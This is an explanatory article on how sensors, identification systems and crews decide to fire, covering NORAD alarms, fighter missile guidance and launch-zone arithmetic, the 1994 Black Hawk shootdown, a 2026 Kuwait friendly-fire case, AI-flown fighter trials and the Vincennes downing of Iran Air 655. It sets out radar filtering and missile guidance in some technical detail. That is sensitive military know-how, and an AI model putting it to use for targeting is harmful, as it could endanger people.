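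How officers handled the alarms is better evidence of sound oversight than the number of alarms that ended safely. Even if each of the 147 possible threats had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.99¹⁴⁷, or about 23%, though alarms at that rate would cause roughly one disaster a year. In the June cases, people at several posts had specific reasons to reject the warning and reached the same conclusion. At Serpukhov-15, more depended on who happened to be on duty, which made the checks above that officer important.

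The Moon, test data and a bad chip each caused a false alarm before NORAD made repairs to prevent the same alarm from recurring. In 1985, after these repairs, GAO reported that "the false events have not stopped".

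## How do a fighter's electronics help its pilot fire a missile?

Unlike NORAD's officers, who could not go and look at the missiles on their screens, a fighter pilot can often fly up to an unknown aircraft and look at it, but that gives up most of a modern missile's range. The alternative is to fire at a symbol on a display. The pilot still decides whether to fire, but almost everything the pilot knows at that moment may come from the electronics.

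### One shot

Suppose a fighter is patrolling at 250 metres per second when its radar detects an aircraft 80 kilometres ahead, flying towards it at 300 metres per second. The two are closing at 550 metres per second. If the missile can reach the target from 36 kilometres, the pilot has 80 seconds before the target is in range.

The radar searches by sweeping a beam a few degrees wide from side to side at several heights. To find a low-flying aircraft, it uses frequency to separate the aircraft's echo from the much stronger echo of the ground. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo (the Doppler effect) by twice the closing speed divided by the wavelength. With a 3-centimetre wavelength, the shift is about 36,700 hertz for a target closing at 550 metres per second. It is at most 16,700 hertz for the ground, which the fighter approaches at no more than its own speed of 250 metres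 per second. Filters can then remove the ground's echo. They may also remove the echo of a target that turns to fly at right angles to the beam, because the fighter is then closing on it no faster than on the ground.

Next the pilot selects the target, and the radar locks on. In the simplest kind of lock, the beam stops searching and stays on one aircraft, which gives a steady measurement of its position and speed. But the radar no longer detects anything else, and the target's radar warning receiver can detect the change and alert the crew. Later radars can follow several aircraft while they keep searching, but they measure each one less often.

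The pilot also has to identify the target. The fighter sends an IFF interrogation, and a correct encrypted reply shows that the target is friendly, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that it is hostile. Some radars can recognise an aircraft's type from the flicker that its spinning engine blades add to the echo, provided the beam reaches the blades. A controller in a radar aircraft may know where the target took off. If none of this is enough, the pilot has to fly close enough to identify the target by eye.

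Meanwhile the computer calculates the launch zone, the band of ranges within which the missile can reach the target. It draws the band as a vertical scale on the pilot's display, and a pointer slides down the scale as the target comes closer. When the pointer is inside the band, a cue signals that a shot is possible, whether or not the target is an enemy.

After the pilot presses the button, the missile has to meet a moving target. Most air-to-air missiles do not chase its current position, as the T5 torpedo did, but follow the rule that sailors use to predict a collision. If another vessel gets closer while its bearing stays the same, the two will collide. A missile therefore turns whenever the direction to its target changes:

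sideways acceleration = a constant × closing speed × rate at which the direction changes

The constant is usually between 3 and 5. With a constant of 4, a closing speed of 1,200 metres per second between missile and target, and a direction that drifts by half a degree per second, the missile has to accelerate sideways at about 42 metres per second squared, a little over 4 g (one g is the acceleration due to gravity).

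### How the launch zone changes when the target turns

A simplified missile averages 900 metres per second and flies for 30 seconds, so it covers 27 kilometres. How far away the pilot can fire depends on what a target flying at 300 metres per second does in those 30 seconds:

- If the target keeps coming, it flies 9 kilometres towards the missile, and the pilot can fire from 27 + 9 = 36 kilometres.
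- If the target turns and flees at once, it flies 9 kilometres away, and the pilot must fire from within 27 − 9 = 18 kilometres.

The missile's maximum range therefore depends on whether the target's pilot reacts, which the computer cannot predict, so many displays mark both ranges. A shot from 35 kilometres works only if the target fails to react, while a shot from 17 is much harder to outrun. The gun directors of 1944 could not predict a target's change of course either, but a shell spent only a few seconds in the air, which left the target less time to turn.

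The 18-kilometre figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the target can reverse direction instantly, which no aircraft can do. At 300 metres per second, a 5 g turn through 180 degrees takes about 19 seconds and leaves the target 3.7 kilometres to one side of its original path. The target then has 11 seconds left to flee. On those figures, the missile could catch it from about 23.5 kilometres.

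Other omissions make the sum too optimistic. A missile's motor burns for only part of the flight, often just a few seconds, then the missile coasts and slows down. One that averages 900 metres per second may be much slower than that at the end, when it most needs speed to follow a turning target. A missile also loses speed far more quickly in the dense air near the ground, and a fighter that is high and fast gives it a better start. There is also a minimum range, since the missile needs time to arm and steer. Real launch-zone computers allow for most of these effects, using tables from simulations and test firings. A pilot cannot check the result in flight and can only judge whether the target is likely to behave as the calculation assumes.

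### What the pilot must do after firing

Missiles differ in how long they need the fighter's help.

| Missile | Signal it follows | Pilot's task after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder | The target's heat | None |
| Sparrow | Echoes of the fighter's radar | Keep the radar on the target until impact |
| Phoenix | Echoes of the fighter's radar, then of its own | Keep tracking until the missile's radar takes over |
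| AMRAAM | A predicted position, updated by radio, then echoes of its own radar | Keep tracking until the missile's radar takes over, or turn away sooner and accept a worse chance |

Popular Science's *How missiles got smart* (2018) dates the Sidewinder to 1953 and describes it as the US Navy's alternative to radar missiles that pilots had to guide. In the early versions, a spinning patterned disc chopped the image of a hot engine into pulses, whose timing showed the engine's direction from the centre of view. The pilot pointed the fighter at the target and listened for a growl in the headphones, which meant that the seeker had found something hot, though it could be the sun or sunlit cloud. The early seeker also needed an almost direct view into a jet pipe, so the pilot had to get behind the target first. Versions from the late 1970s onwards could home from the front as well, and the current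 one can follow a target that the pilot selects by looking at it through a helmet sight.

The Sparrow carried a radar receiver but no transmitter, so the fighter had to illuminate the target with its own radar for the missile's whole flight. During that time, the pilot could turn only as far as the radar antenna could swivel. In the imaginary shot from 36 kilometres, the fighter flies another 7.5 kilometres towards the enemy while the missile is in the air, and the two aircraft are 19.5 kilometres apart at impact. If the enemy has also fired, the pilot may have to choose between guiding the missile and dodging the enemy's.

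The Phoenix missile, which the Navy's F-14 carried from the 1970s, had its own small radar for the last part of its flight. Until then, it relied on the F-14's radar, which divided its time among several targets. In a 1973 test, one F-14 launched six Phoenix missiles at six drones within 38 seconds and hit four. The missile weighed around 450 kilograms. The Navy fired it in combat only three times, all in 1999, without a hit.

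AMRAAM, in American service since 1991, uses a similar arrangement but weighs about a third as much. It flies towards the point where the fighter's computer predicts the target will be, and the fighter radios corrections. If the missile's own radar takes over when it is 15 kilometres from the target, the pilot in the example can turn away after 17.5 seconds, with the enemy still 26 kilometres off. Turning away 10 seconds earlier would leave the missile with an outdated prediction. In those 10 seconds, a target flying at 250 metres per second could make a 3 g turn that put it about 1.4 kilometres from the predicted point, and the missile might not find it.

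The Sidewinder and AMRAAM protect the pilot better than the Sparrow but give the pilot less control over what the missile hits. A Sparrow pilot who recognised a mistake in time could usually make the missile miss by breaking the radar lock. Nobody can call back a Sidewinder after launch, and an AMRAAM that has switched on its own radar will attack any suitable target it finds near the intended target's predicted position.

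### Sparrow and Sidewinder over Vietnam

The Sparrow and early Sidewinder missiles were designed to shoot down bombers, which fly high and turn slowly. The Navy and the Air Force relied on them so heavily that the first versions of their main fighter, the F-4 Phantom, had no gun. From 1965, Phantom crews over North Vietnam faced small fighters that turned hard at low altitude.

Counts differ slightly, but between 1965 and 1968 American crews fired roughly 330 Sparrows, which shot down about 27 aircraft, a success rate of 8%. They also fired just under 190 Sidewinders, which shot down nearly 30, a rate of about 15%. In 1968 the Navy asked Captain Frank Ault, who had commanded an aircraft carrier, to find out why so few missiles succeeded. His report, published in January 1969, covered almost 600 missiles of all types in about 360 engagements and put the chance of a kill at about one for every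 ten attempts to fire.

The Ault Report followed the missile from the factory through storage, the ship, the aircraft and the repair shop, and found trouble at every stage rather than a single decisive fault like the Mark 14 torpedo's firing pin. Missiles were exposed to repeated carrier landings, damp and rough handling. Crews at sea often lacked the equipment to test the missile and the fighter's radar together, so each could pass inspection but fail to work with the other. Pilots had fired few missiles in training, mostly at targets that flew straight. In combat, many fired from outside the launch zone because they could not judge where it was during a turning fight. The zone that crews had memorised for a steady target shrank and changed shape when the target turned, and early Phantoms gave pilots little help in judging it.

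For this reason, the 8% and 15% do not measure how well the missiles worked when crews used them correctly. Some crews fired two at one target to improve their chances, and a few fired with little hope of hitting, to make an enemy break off an attack. But many missiles failed to guide after launch, or their motors never lit, so it would also be wrong to blame the crews for everything, as the Bureau of Ordnance had done with the torpedoes.

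Crews could also seldom take advantage of the Sparrow's range. The sky over North Vietnam was full of American aircraft, the Phantom's radar could not tell one type from another, and IFF could at best confirm that an aircraft was friendly. For most of the war, commanders therefore required crews to identify a target by eye before they fired. The MiG-21 was so small that a pilot facing one head-on might not recognise it until it was about 3 kilometres away. The Sparrow needed at least 1.5 kilometres to arm and steer, and the two aircraft closed at 500 metres per second, so the crew had about 3 seconds to recognise the MiG and fire. They usually missed that chance and, once the aircraft had passed each other, ended up in a close fight, where the missile performed worst.

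Crews could work around this rule by sending one Phantom ahead to identify the target by sight while another stayed back, ready to shoot. The rule still made the Sparrow much less useful, but commanders accepted that to avoid shooting down their own aircraft. Late in the war the Air Force partly solved the problem with equipment called Combat Tree, which triggered the identification transponders in North Vietnamese fighters by imitating the signal from North Vietnamese radars. The replies identified the aircraft as enemies, which radio replies rarely did, but the method worked only while the North Vietnamese left their transponders on.

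After the Ault Report, the Navy set up the Topgun training course. When regular air fighting resumed in 1972, the Navy shot down about twelve enemy aircraft for each one it lost in air combat, up from two or three before. The Air Force, which had focused more on equipment, stayed at about two to one. Training is the usual explanation and probably the main one, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The Navy's squadrons also had a better version of the Sidewinder, flew in a different area, and fought so few battles that a handful of losses would have changed the ratio.

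### Why the Sparrow did better in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, American F-15C pilots shot down 23 Iraqi aircraft with about 67 Sparrows, a success rate of 34%, four times the Vietnam rate. They also fired 12 Sidewinders and scored 8 kills. Pilots fired from beyond visual range in about half of the coalition's victories over aeroplanes.

The missiles had improved, since transistors had replaced the vacuum tubes of the early Sparrows, and the F-15's radar could pick out aircraft flying close to the ground. Radar aircraft called AWACS (airborne warning and control system) tracked most flights from take-off, and the F-15C could both interrogate IFF and recognise some aircraft types from the radar echoes of their engines. Commanders could therefore let F-15C pilots fire without identifying the target by sight if more than one source indicated that it was hostile, and no coalition fighter shot down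 a friendly aircraft.

Still, the better electronics were not the only reason for this success. Many Iraqi pilots were poorly trained, and some were trying to escape to Iran and did not manoeuvre. American Navy and Marine pilots fired 21 Sparrows in the same war for one kill. They got fewer good opportunities, partly because their aircraft lacked the F-15C's means of identification and because commanders gave the most promising patrol areas to the Air Force. F-16 pilots fired 36 Sidewinders and hit nothing. At least 20 of those launches were accidents caused by the layout of the buttons on the control stick.

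### The Black Hawks, 1994

Three years later, over the same country, F-15C pilots with the same means of identification shot down two American helicopters. The United States and its allies were patrolling northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two Army Black Hawks were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish staff across the area, while an AWACS aircraft over Turkey controlled the traffic. The two F-15 pilots arrived believing that no other coalition aircraft had entered the area that day. Both helicopters had crashed within about eight minutes of the lead pilot first detecting them, killing all 26 people aboard.

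The lead pilot first checked the contacts electronically, interrogating them in two IFF modes. For one mode, the helicopters' transponders were set to a code that was correct outside the patrol area but wrong inside it, and nobody had made sure the Army crews knew the difference. In the other, encrypted mode, which should still have worked, the pilot briefly saw a friendly reply, then nothing. Investigators never established for certain why that mode failed.

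The pilot also asked the AWACS crew, who reported no known aircraft there. Some of the crew had been in contact with the Black Hawks earlier, and their screens had shown the helicopters' friendly signals. When the lead pilot reported a second time, a controller confirmed radar contacts at the position but did not tell him that friendly replies were coming from the same place.

So the pilots went to look, as the rules required. An F-15 flying at 450 knots gains about 165 metres every second on a helicopter flying at 130, so it covers the last kilometre in 6 seconds. The Black Hawks were dark green and carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look more like the Hind, a Soviet helicopter that Iraq flew. The lead pilot identified them as Hinds. The second pilot made his own pass from farther away and reported that he could see two aircraft, which the leader took as confirmation.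 The second pilot later told investigators that he had not identified them as hostile, and that he had expected to see Hinds because his leader had just named them. The leader fired an AMRAAM and his wingman fired a Sidewinder, and both missiles hit.

The pilots' visual check was not independent of their electronic one. Their IFF interrogation had produced no steady reply and the controller knew of no friendly traffic, so they approached the helicopters expecting to find an enemy. The wingman's visual check was even less independent. Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational scholar who wrote a book about the case, traced it to months of what he called "practical drift", in which each unit slowly replaced written procedures with habits that suited its own work. Army helicopter crews had come to fly as though the fighters' rules did not apply to them, and AWACS crews had come to treat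 helicopters as someone else's responsibility. The Air Force court-martialled one AWACS officer, who was acquitted.

When the IFF set gave the pilots a doubtful answer, they checked by eye, as a careful person should, so they did not trust their machines too much. Over Vietnam, visual identification had protected friendly aircraft, but it required pilots to give up most of the Sparrow's range. In 1994 the pilots gave up the same range, but the check did not protect the Black Hawks because they relied too heavily on a glance at high speed.

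### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

In the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters in one morning. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its 2 March statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected safely. About a month later, a surface-to-air missile shot down one of the pilots again, this time over Iran, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down*.

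Many readers took "air defenses" to mean a missile battery on the ground, though the phrase can also cover fighters. Within a day, news coverage cast doubt on that reading. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, said that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and shot down all three aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, unnamed sources also said that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and that ground fire was "no longer the leading theory". The defence publisher Janes calls the single-fighter account uncorroborated.

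The physical evidence fits an attack by a fighter better than one by a ground-based missile battery, but does not prove it. Video shows one F-15E flying steady and level before a fairly small explosion, then spinning down without its two tail fins. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) compares the warheads of the missiles a Hornet could have used: 9.4 kilograms in a Sidewinder, 20 in an AMRAAM and 29 to 40 in a Sparrow. It also says that the F-15E has no sensor to warn of heat-seeking missiles, whereas a radar-guided missile would have set off the radar warning receiver and given the crew a reason to manoeuvre. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, thinks three crews would be more likely to survive small missiles fired from behind than large ones fired from the ground,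 but he does not rule out a ground launch. He also notes that Kuwaiti fighters were already hunting drones in the area, so even a radar warning might not have alarmed the Americans.

None of this explains why anyone fired. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot normally interrogates an aircraft by IFF, goes to look at it if there is no friendly reply, and attacks only if it shows hostile intent. He said an F-15E is "pretty hard to mistake" for an Iranian aircraft. It is not known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, whether the codes matched, or whether the Kuwaiti pilot checked either. In 1994, two trained pilots completed the first two of these steps and still chose the wrong target.

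If one pilot fired all three missiles, a single mistake may have caused all three losses. A pilot who has decided that one aircraft in a formation is hostile has no obvious reason to judge the next one differently. The Kuwaitis were also expecting an attack after an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. Janes reports that Iranian pilots who say they bombed an American camp in Kuwait told an interviewer that their raid caused the confusion, though the pilots have an interest in saying so.

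Some commentators drew lessons before there were any findings. On 5 March, two days after the first reports of a Kuwaiti fighter, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) mentioned the Hornet account but said the general consensus pointed to a Patriot battery. It treated the losses as a warning about handing judgement to software, while conceding that the cause might never come out. If a Patriot battery fired, its software might have been at fault, but if the reports about the Hornet are right, a pilot chose to fire, as in the Black Hawk shootdown.

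The official findings had still not been published in the autumn. In late September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information had not fully explained the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire but gives no cause. Neither Kuwait nor the American command has confirmed which weapon hit them, according to the aviation site Air Data News. The case is so far evidence of a failure to identify friendly aircraft, but nothing published shows that automation caused it.

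### Many sensors, one symbol

The 1994 pilots had to combine an intermittent IFF reply, a controller's words and a glimpse of green paint in their heads. In newer fighters such as the F-35, computers do much of this. They combine data from the radar, heat cameras and receivers for enemy radio signals with reports from other aircraft, then show the pilot one symbol for each object, labeled with its probable identity. This saves a lot of work and can reveal a contradiction that a busy pilot would miss.

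As with the second check in the imaginary battery, a second sensor adds little to the label unless its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Sharing data between aircraft makes this harder to ensure, because an apparent second report may be the first one, sent back by another aircraft over a data link. Designers therefore have to track where each piece of data originated. Software can also fail to merge reports of the same aircraft. In the mid-2010s, the Pentagon's test office reported that early F-35 software sometimes showed one aircraft as several when sensors disagreed slightly about its position.

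A pilot looking at a single clear symbol is less likely to notice such trouble than one looking at three cluttered displays. Showing which sensors support a label, and which are providing no data, makes the trouble somewhat easier to notice if the pilot has time to check.

### Taking the controls to avoid the ground

American fighters now act without waiting for the pilot when they are about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of which way is up, are concentrating on a target, or have passed out in a hard turn. For decades, aircraft gave a spoken or flashing warning, which could not help an unconscious pilot. The warning also had to come early enough for a pilot to react, so it often went off during dives that the pilot had under control, and pilots learned to ignore it.

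The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, which the Air Force began to use in its F-16s in 2014, works differently:

1. The computer finds the aircraft's position on a stored map of the height of the terrain.
2. Several times a second, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g from that moment.
3. As long as that path clears the ground by a set margin, the computer does nothing.
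4. When the margin is about to disappear, it takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, it hands back control. The pilot can override it throughout.

The automatic system can wait much longer than a warning could, because no human has to react. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 177 metres of height each second, and a 5 g pull-up takes about another 470 metres. A warning that gave the pilot 5 seconds to respond would have to sound at 1,350 metres, a height at which many pilots in a practice attack would be diving on purpose. The automatic system can wait until the aircraft is a little above 470 metres. Hardly any pilot intends to be that low in such a dive, so the system is nearly always right to act when it does. The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not get in the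 pilot's way, and their third that it avoid the collision.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 nosed down and accelerated past the speed of sound while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. At about 2,700 metres the automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, and the student woke during the recovery. By the early 2020s, the system's developers credited it with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. Nobody can prove that all of those pilots would have hit the ground, but flight-recorder data are strong evidence in cases where the pilot was unconscious. The Air Force has since added the system to the F-35.

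Auto GCAS's record does not support letting computers decide when to fire. The system works from a map of fixed terrain, while a missile launch depends on identifying an aircraft whose crew may be hiding. The pilot and the designer of Auto GCAS always want the same outcome, and a needless pull-up usually does little damage, whereas a wrong decision about a missile launch kills people.

### AI at the controls

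Computers have also begun to fly in simulated dogfights. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which a program by the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. Both sides had only guns, and the program was given its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor provides. The program had learned by trial and error in an enormous number of simulated fights.

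DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. In 2023 AI programs flew it in mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, and the two aircraft passed within about 600 metres of each other. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but according to DARPA they never had to during the dogfights. Engineers rewrote more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights, which shows how much correction the programs needed after leaving the simulator. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing tested a program that flew a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire.

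Drones are also beginning to fire air-to-air missiles in tests. The first two prototypes of the US Air Force's "collaborative combat aircraft", drones meant to accompany piloted fighters, flew in August and October 2025. That December, an Australian MQ-28 drone destroyed a target drone with an AMRAAM, a few days after Turkey announced that its Kızılelma had done the same with a Turkish radar-guided missile. These trials are good evidence that software can fly a fighter well and bring a missile into its launch zone. They are much weaker evidence that software can identify a target, because the testers had chosen the target in advance and kept other aircraft away.

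The US Air Force has said that a person will authorise its drones to use weapons. That person will be in another aircraft or on the ground, relying on the drone's sensors and a radio link. If the IFF reply is doubtful, they can send the drone for a closer look, but they will see the result on a screen.

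## Why did the USS Vincennes shoot down an airliner?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route, but the ship's officers believed they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. Like the pilots who shot down the Black Hawks six years later, they had started from a misleading IFF result and then relied on what their colleagues told them.

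Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. Navy engineers used the ship's tapes to reconstruct the aircraft's path and many of the crew's button presses. The tapes did not record what the captain and his closest advisers did at their own displays.

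### What Aegis did and what people did

The Navy built Aegis, the *Vincennes*'s air-defence system, to protect ships against Soviet attacks with many missiles at once. Its radar steers its beams electronically, so it can track many objects without turning an antenna. Computers calculate each object's course, speed and height, compare these with rules the captain has entered, and work out when one of the ship's missiles could reach it. The ship guides its missile towards a predicted meeting point, then illuminates the target with a second radar for the last few seconds. The missile homes in on the echo, as the Sparrow did.

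Captains can choose how much of this happens without them:

| Setting | What the computers do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Track the object and calculate a shot | Choose the target and order each engagement |
| Semi-automatic | Also pick out objects that fit the captain's rules and prepare the engagement | Give the order to fire |
| Automatic | Also fire at objects that fit the rules | Enable firing beforehand, and stop an engagement that looks wrong |

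People ordered the launch on 3 July. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key at 9:54:05 by the ship's clock. Three seconds later the anti-air warfare coordinator, the officer whose console controlled the engagement, pressed the button that selected the missile. He had pressed the wrong button several times in the previous minute. A colleague had asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times in vain because the coordinator had not finished his part of the sequence. That colleague authorised firing at 9:54:19, and the first missile left three seconds later.

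A sailor had also entered the airliner's label, "unknown, assumed enemy", because standing orders required it for every aircraft coming out of Iran. One of the computers' rules that day did mark some very fast objects as enemies, but only at speeds of 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and the airliner was flying at about 385 knots when the ship fired its missiles.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only its data. But the automatic setting would not necessarily have been safer, because Aegis could not tell an Airbus from a fighter and the result would have depended on the rules the captain had entered.

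### The *Stark*, which did not fire

Fourteen months earlier, another American captain in the Persian Gulf had made the opposite mistake and failed to defend his ship. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both attacked merchant ships. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the crew of the frigate USS *Stark* tracked an approaching Iraqi aircraft. Iraqi aircraft often flew in the area and had not attacked American warships, so the crew expected this one to turn away too. They radioed it twice but did not fire, and they had not set the ship's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for shooting down missiles, to automatic. The Iraqi pilot, apparently by mistake, fired two missiles that hit the frigate and killed 37 sailors. The Navy removed the captain from command.

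Under the new rules of engagement that followed, commanders did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. In effect, the Navy had accepted more false alarms to miss fewer attackers. Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the considerations behind Rogers's decision.

More recent events also gave the crew reason to expect an F-14. Intelligence officers had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and F-14s had flown from the airfield every day since. On three of the previous four days, their patrols had begun at about 10 a.m. by the ship's clock, close to the airliner's takeoff time of 9:47.

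Iran had bought its F-14s to fight other aircraft. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) says there was no intelligence that Iran had adapted them to carry anti-ship missiles, though analysts thought it could have. Samuel Cox directed the Navy's history office, and his account is much harsher on Rogers than the official one.

### A gunfight beneath an air route

That morning small Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. Rogers sent his helicopter to watch them, and at 9:15 its crew reported that a boat had fired on the helicopter. The *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* hurried towards the boats and opened fire at 9:43, after Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the American commander in the Gulf, had given permission by radio.

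During the fight, the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters. It was about a mile from the centre of the air route between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, and the control tower did not warn its pilot about the battle. Three minutes later, a round jammed in the cruiser's forward gun, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the rear gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the darkened room from which Rogers was commanding the ship.

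The crew measured distance in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) and height in feet (1,000 feet is about 305 metres), and one explanation of what went wrong involves these units.

| Ship's time | Distance, nautical miles | Recorded height, feet | What the crew reported or later remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | 900 | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An F-14 |
| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 | A radio warning gives 7,000 feet |
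| 9:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | A radio warning gives 10,000 feet, but one operator remembers a descent |
| 9:53 | 15 | About 11,000 | One operator remembers 7,700 feet |
| 9:54:22, launch | 10 | 12,950 | One operator remembers 7,800 feet |
| 9:54:43, impact | 8 | 13,500 | Several remember 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

At 9:51 Rogers's air-warfare adviser told Less that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told them to warn it first. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Waiting gave him about a minute and a half more at the speed the aircraft was flying. He believed that an F-14 might carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, and the ship's defences became less effective against targets closer than 10 miles.

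### How the airliner became an F-14

The airliner's transponder sent the correct civil code for the whole flight. The code that suggested a fighter almost certainly came from another aircraft.

The sailor responsible for identifying contacts selected the aircraft on his display while it was still near the runway, then questioned it with a separate IFF (identification friend or foe) control panel. This panel received replies from a set distance, which did not change when the selected aircraft moved, and he left the setting alone for almost 90 seconds. By then the airliner had flown on, but the panel was still set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, where military aircraft stood on the ground. Layers of air over the Gulf were bending radio signals along the surface that day, so a reply could reach the ship from much farther away than usual.

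He saw a military reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence had associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced a possible F-14 on the ship's internal circuit. Aegis, which matched IFF replies to individual radar tracks, never linked that code to the airliner and showed the civil code throughout. The crew therefore had two conflicting sources of IFF information, and the less reliable one suggested an F-14.

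An Iranian C-130 transport was sending a different military code, 11, which someone could have confused with 1100. But the plane took off at almost the same moment as the missile launch, about four minutes after the F-14 report. Its signal could explain what some sailors remembered seeing later, but is a poor explanation for the first identification.

The sailor had also checked the airline schedule when the aircraft first appeared, but did not find the flight. Cox blames the darkness of the room, the flight's delay and a difference in time zones. Less's command had not sent its ships a commercial timetable until 28 June. At about 9:51 an officer in the room jumped up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

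The false F-14 report changed what people did. The adviser identified the aircraft as an F-14 when he asked Less for agreement, Less cited this as one of his reasons for agreeing, and the ship's crew called the aircraft an Iranian fighter in later warnings on the military frequency. Each of these made it harder for anyone to reconsider whether it was an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later argued that the report had not been critical, since without it the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

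### Why the pilot did not answer

The crew warned the aircraft on the military and international distress frequencies. The number of warnings was nine according to Fogarty's summary, ten according to Cox, and twelve according to the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci.

Most of these warnings were on the military frequency. According to Less's own briefing for newly arrived ships, neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer there, so silence was almost useless for telling them apart. The pilot could have heard the warnings on the international frequency if he had tuned a radio to it, as the United States had asked all aircraft in the Gulf to do in a 1987 notice. But he was busy with the climb and with two air-traffic control centres, and Fogarty thought he probably wasn't listening.

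If he had been, he would have had to realise that the warnings were for him. They gave a course, speed and position but no flight number, and only the last one, from the frigate USS *Sides*, mentioned the civil transponder code. The ships had a single radio suitable for civil frequencies, and changing its preset channels could take an hour, so their crews could not easily speak to the controllers who were talking to the pilot.

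Following a warship's order could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways crew had turned as the USS *Halyburton* instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

The crew of the *Sides* also aimed a fire-control radar at Flight 655. A fighter's radar warning receiver would have detected the radar, and the pilot might have turned away. Airliners normally have no such receiver, so the lack of a reaction was again no evidence of hostility.

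### A climb reported as a dive

In the final minute, the tactical information coordinator, a sailor whose job was to keep the officers informed, reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. He repeated the report whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was shouting.

The ship's successive radio warnings gave the aircraft's height as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. The sailors who read out those figures had taken them correctly from their displays, but nobody in command compared them and saw that the aircraft was climbing.

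Aegis made it unnecessarily hard to tell that the airliner was climbing. Rogers and his senior officers faced four large screens that showed each aircraft's position and movement over the surface, but not its height. Individual consoles showed height only as a number, and only for the track the operator had selected. To recognise a climb, an operator had to remember one number and compare it with a later one. The airliner rose 550 feet between missile launch and impact, so someone who looked twice, ten seconds apart, would have seen the number change from 12,950 to roughly 13,200.

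The screens also showed the air route as a single line, although the route was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was about 3.4 miles from the centre, well inside the route, but the distance looked suspicious to Rogers, who had noticed that airliners usually kept to the line.

The descent reports may have come from a confusion of track numbers. American ships shared their radar tracks by a data link, and each track had a four-digit number. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as 4474, while the *Sides* reported it as 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman.

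According to Cox, Rogers then asked about track 4474, and someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true of the distant aircraft, which was about to land on a carrier. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Machine Failing* treats the same account more cautiously and traces it to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. Ding argues that Aegis should at least have alerted the crew when it changed a track number.

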